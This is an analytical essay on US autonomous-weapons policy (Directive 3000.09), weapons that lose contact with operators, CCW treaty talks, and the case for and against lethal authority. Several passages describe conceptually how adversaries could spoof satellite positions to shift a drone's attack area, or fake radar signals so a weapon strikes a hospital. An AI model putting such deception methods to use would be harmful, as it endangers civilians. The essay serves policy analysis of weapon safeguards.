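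Many weapons that lose contact after launch do not count as autonomous under the directive. It classes a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the targets they selected will be in view when its seeker switches on. This is reasonable for a missile that flies for two minutes towards a known formation of tanks. But the classification depends on what will be in the seeker's view, and an adversary may be able to change that by moving a decoy into view or shifting the missile's calculated position.

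### The lost-communications clause

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they could not pick new targets themselves if communications failed or deteriorated. Such weapons are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2023 version does not include this requirement.

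| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not pick new targets | No separate rule, but degraded communications count as a cause of failure |
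| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed platforms and staffed bases | Also those defending unmanned vehicles and vessels |
| Urgent waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews |

Suppose an operator tells an armed drone to attack a particular radar truck, and the link then fails. Under the 2012 clause, the drone could still attack that truck, but its design had to prevent it from looking for another. A drone designed to look for another needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

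Under the 2023 version, the need for senior review depends on how people intend to use the weapon, whereas the old clause concerned what its design would allow when it lost contact. If the drone's makers intend it to hunt for new targets once the link fails, it has an autonomous mode and normally needs the same senior approval. Otherwise it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons in service are capable of fully autonomous action and that only policy limits them to semi-autonomous use. If a software setting is all that keeps such a weapon from choosing its own targets, an intruder who changes that setting can make it autonomous. A weapon without the software to select new targets would be much harder to misuse this way.

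The old clause did not apply to weapons that the Pentagon had approved as autonomous, and it could not help if a false satellite signal led the drone to the wrong truck. But it did limit what a drone could attack after losing contact, without requiring the drone to work out why the link had failed.

### Weapons outside the review

The directive does not apply to mines, although a mine is the clearest example of a weapon that acts while out of contact with its operators. CAPTOR, a US Navy mine from the Cold War, waited in deep water and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. The directive would apply to an underwater drone that waited in the same place and launched the same torpedo.

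Some weapons supervised by an operator are also exempt from senior review. They may defend bases, crewed platforms and, since 2023, unmanned vehicles and vessels, provided they select only materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, and not people. By definition, their operators must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The operator can be aboard if the ship is crewed, but has to supervise an unmanned vessel hundreds of kilometres away by radio. If an adversary jams that radio, the weapon loses the supervision that justified its exemption but may still be able to fire.

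In urgent cases, senior officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive does not ban any particular weapon. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who explained the 2023 version to reporters, as confirming this and saying that the policy does not cover early laboratory work or field experiments.

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. Public reports do not make clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so some of the 2023 provisions may no longer apply.

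Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in June how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. His office reported that he also asked whether anyone had assessed the risk that an adversary might cause an incident with an American weapon to make allies withdraw permission to use their bases or airspace. To do this, an adversary would need to steer only one weapon on one occasion.

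Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organising to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes December guidance for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### Attacking the limit itself

Limits on time and area are attractive for an isolated weapon because its commander can set them before launch, and sometimes they are nearly the only control anyone has. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier in which ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, explained that AI identified the targets within a selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

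A weapon can stay within an area limit only if it can determine its position correctly. Suppose a commander permits attacks within a square 10 kilometres on each side, and a false satellite signal makes the drone calculate its position as 3 kilometres east of where it really is. The area in which the drone will attack then shifts 3 kilometres west. It could attack anything in a strip of 30 square kilometres outside the western edge of the permitted square, and it will not attack in a strip of the same size inside the eastern edge. An adversary could use this error to cause an atrocity in the western strip or to protect an air-defence battery in the eastern one.

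If a weapon measures its time limit by satellite signals, an adversary who sets the signal an hour behind may give the weapon an extra hour in which to attack, while a signal that runs ahead can end its mission early. This is easier to prevent than a false position, because the weapon can measure the limit with its own quartz clock, which a radio signal cannot change.

However, a time limit confines a fast weapon only loosely. A drone whose 30-minute timer keeps it within 36 kilometres of its launch point can still reach anywhere in a circle of about 4,070 square kilometres, roughly 40 times the area of the commander's square. The one-hour limit in the Hague rule confined mines much better because they drift slowly. Designers can combine a geofence for normal use with a timer that still works if the geofence fails. Limiting the number of warheads also helps, since a drone with one warhead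 can make only one wrong attack, however wrong its sensor data.

A weapon may also stay within its limits and still attack people the commander did not expect to be there. A car travelling at 60 km/h crosses a square 10 km wide in ten minutes, so knowledge of who is inside can be out of date soon after launch. If a convoy of refugees enters the area, an operator can send that information to a weapon in contact, but a weapon out of contact has to recognise the convoy itself.

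### What Britain, NATO and the United Nations have agreed

British policy does not always require a weapon to have a live link to a human operator. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. But it argued that real-time supervision could be inappropriately restrictive in some cases, such as defending a ship against missiles too fast for people to react to. People can instead exercise control through limits set in advance, so the reliability of those limits is especially important.

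NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of governability, under which members should be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle does not cover how to deactivate a weapon that is out of contact.

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing, as well as the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. Another calls for risk assessment throughout design, testing and deployment. A state could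 meet the security principle by considering the danger and then accepting it.

Supporters of a treaty hoped to go further in 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru circulated a draft mandate for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted one a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

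The CCW works by consensus, however, so one country can block a decision that all the others support. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night of the November Review Conference in Geneva. A proposal to negotiate a "protocol", which would have been binding, became one for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

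A group of government experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news service Jurist, and states will decide only at the end whether the result should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

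Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that Russia and the United States can each still veto binding rules in the CCW. The Swiss assessment does not contradict this, since the experts now have a mandate they lacked before. But these talks are unlikely to produce a binding rule on lost contact before 2028, and may never produce one.

Russia's argument about existing law has some force. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires those responsible for an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. That duty is difficult to apply to an isolated weapon, because a commander who learns of a mistake has no way to call off the attack, and the weapon, which could call it off, may not recognise the mistake. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it lands within a minute or two, whereas an isolated drone may search for hours.

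In 2021 the ICRC proposed more specific rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. The rules would limit the duration, area and scale of use of other autonomous weapons, and require human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate them in time. Taken literally, the supervision requirement would prohibit most weapons that attack while isolated, even those that target only ships or radars.

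### The case against lethal authority

A weapon has lethal authority if it may choose and attack targets without a further human decision. The case for withholding this authority from isolated weapons has four premises:

1. Nobody can rule out that an isolated weapon has been compromised.
2. A compromised weapon can do grave harm, and one attack may compromise a whole fleet.
3. Protective measures aboard the weapon do not reduce this risk enough.
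4. Contact with a person reduces it further.

If all four are true, a weapon that loses contact should attack only targets that a person has already chosen, or none. The 2012 clause applied the first of these rules to one class of weapon.

### Whether certainty is the right standard

The first premise has the most technical support. No onboard check can rule out every deception or intrusion, so such checks cannot fully resolve the question about subverted weapons that Vignard raised in the UNIDIR paper.

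The philosopher Michał Klincewicz reached a similar conclusion. His paper *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015) addresses the argument that robots would be better soldiers because fear and anger would not make them disobey orders. Klincewicz argued that a robot could act sensibly in war only if it could work out which of countless changing facts matter to its decision. This would require very complex software with flaws that hackers could exploit, and he concluded that the consequences of a hacked weapon would outweigh the benefits of obedience.

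In the HACMS trials, attackers who controlled the helicopter's camera software could not disturb its flight, which counts against part of this argument. But target-recognition software is among the most complex on a weapon, and its output determines what an autonomous weapon attacks. Isolating that software from the flight controls would not prevent an attack on the wrong target.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept the first premise but deny that it matters. Nobody can rule out error or manipulation in human crews either, and armed forces have given far more destructive weapons to isolated crews, most famously that of the Soviet submarine B-59.

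On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers tracked the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The United States had told Moscow about this signal, but the crew had not received the message. B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were nearly flat and the air inside was dangerously hot. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo. After talking to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, Savitsky decided to surface instead. Other veterans have disputed how close the crew came to firing.

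The submarine's equipment was working and the explosions the crew heard were real, but the crew did not have the message that would have explained them. If Orlov's account is right, isolation nearly led people to make the kind of mistake that critics fear from machines.

The critics' best reply is that crews fail in different ways. An intruder cannot alter an officer's judgement overnight or introduce the same error into every crew. Each of the four Soviet submarines in the area carried a nuclear torpedo, and each captain had to judge separately what was happening. Aboard B-59, the officers could also argue with one another.

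Defenders can answer that this was partly luck, because Arkhipov could have been aboard one of the other three submarines. The four crews also shared training, orders and a lack of news, so their judgements were not fully independent. B-59 is therefore a poor argument for trusting isolated machines, but it shows that putting people aboard does not remove the danger of isolation. It also suggests that requiring certainty of a machine is less fair than asking whether it would do more or less harm than the crew or weapon that would replace it.

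### How much damage one compromise can do

Paul Scharre made the fullest case for the second premise in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security. He measured the danger of an autonomous weapon by the damage it could do before a person regained control. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person has to act before each new attack, so a fault may cause one wrong attack before somebody notices. An autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. If others of its type shared the fault, many could fail at once.

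Scharre's argument holds even if machines make no more mistakes than people, because one flaw can affect many weapons at once. Suppose an armed force sends out 100 weapons, each with a 1% chance of compromise. If the compromises are independent, the chance of losing ten or more weapons is below one in a million. If they all come from one shared flaw, there is a 1% chance that the adversary controls all 100. Both cases average one compromised weapon per operation, so an average error rate does not show the difference between them, though one may end in a tragedy and the other may start a war.

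Scharre's measure also shows why isolation matters. A supervised weapon can do damage only until its operator notices and intervenes, perhaps within seconds. An isolated weapon can keep doing damage until contact resumes or it runs out of fuel or ammunition.

Limits on the weapons and how they are launched can reduce the harm from a compromise even if nobody detects it. If each of the 100 weapons has one warhead and a 30-minute timer independent of its main computer, an adversary who controls all of them gets at most 100 strikes, all within half an hour and in range of the launch points. A commander who sends out ten at a time cuts the maximum to ten strikes and can stop the next launch if the first goes wrong.

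The critics can reply that the limits best protected from deception also restrict the weapon least. A timer and a warhead count limit how long a weapon can attack and how many times, but they can't stop it from hitting a bus instead of a tank. One hundred strikes on a city in half an hour would be a catastrophe even if every timer worked. Narrower limits, such as a geofence or a list of permitted targets, depend on position data and the output of recognition software, either of which the adversary may have falsified.

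The second premise is therefore convincing for large fleets and for weapons that roam widely near civilians. It is much weaker for a single torpedo that travels through an empty stretch of sea and becomes harmless if it misses, as the Hague rule requires.

### Whether measures aboard the weapon are enough

Whether onboard protection is sufficient depends partly on the target. Designers can make an unauthorised nuclear explosion very unlikely by requiring physical conditions and a code that a person has to enter. But no physical switch can confirm that a vehicle is carrying soldiers rather than a family.

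Defenders can point to weapons with simpler targets. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area, detects radars by their transmissions and dives at them. A radar emits a distinctive signal that a hospital normally does not, so a designer could write a simple test for that signal and analyse the test thoroughly. But an adversary who knew the test could place a transmitter with the same signal on a hospital roof, and the weapon would attack the hospital while following its instructions correctly.

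A designer can add a second test of a different kind, and the adversary can adapt to it. Each added test makes deception harder, but none reveals what a person nearby might know, such as that the transmitter arrived on the roof that morning. The third premise is most plausible where the adversary controls the surroundings and has time to prepare them. It is least plausible in the open ocean, where there are few civilians and a convincing false ship is hard to build.

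Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that commanders, programmers and manufacturers would probably all escape legal responsibility for unlawful harm by such a weapon, largely because nobody had intended or foreseen it. This objection applies however well the weapon is protected. If an adversary steered the weapon, responsibility would be even harder to establish. The adversary would bear most of the blame, but investigators might be unable to identify it, and the explosion might have destroyed the weapon's records.

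A reasonable answer is that the risk is now easy to foresee. Directive 3000.09 lists spoofing, decoys and cyberattacks among the causes of failure, so an American commander could hardly claim that they were unforeseeable. Courts could hold a commander responsible for launching an isolated weapon near civilians without adequate limits. They would need proof of recklessness or negligence, which is harder to establish than a deliberate attack and is not always enough for a war crime.

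### Whether a link makes the weapon safer

The fourth premise is that a person in contact would stop mistaken attacks, but people don't always do so. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew fired, and both airmen died. Scharre used the Patriot's accidents as examples of how complex systems fail even when trained people supervise them. An operator who sees only the weapon's data may be fooled by the same deception.

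An adversary can also jam a link or send forged commands through it, as the Ukrainian unit did with Russian drones. Defenders of autonomy can therefore argue that requiring weapons to stay in contact would make them easier to stop and, if the link were badly designed, easier to steal.

Critics have a good answer to the hijacking problem, which is that designers could make the receiver accept only a signed order to stop. An adversary who forged that order could end the mission early but could not choose a target. The remaining weakness is jamming, which would prevent a real order from arriving.

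To cover that case, the weapon could require recent permission to attack, such as a signed and numbered message received within the last ten minutes. Jamming would then remove its authority to attack within ten minutes, and replaying an old permission would not restore it. The weapon would not have to determine whether a jammer, a fault or a mountain had blocked the signal. An intruder who controlled the main computer could ignore the rule, so a separate protected component would have to check each permission and control the firing circuit.

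This design lets an adversary disarm the weapon by jamming, a problem that autonomy was partly meant to solve. Underwater, where a message may take hours to arrive, the rule would leave a vehicle without authority to attack for most of its mission. A navy would have to give up such attacks or approve particular targets before departure.

For weapons that hunt for people or vehicles on land, the loss seems worth accepting, because a commander can often try again after jamming prevents an attack but cannot undo an attack on the wrong people. The loss is more serious when the weapon protects somebody, because an unmanned escort that stops firing under jamming may let a missile reach a crewed ship. An operator aboard that ship could keep control of the escort over a short directional radio or laser link, which is much harder to jam than a link to a distant headquarters.
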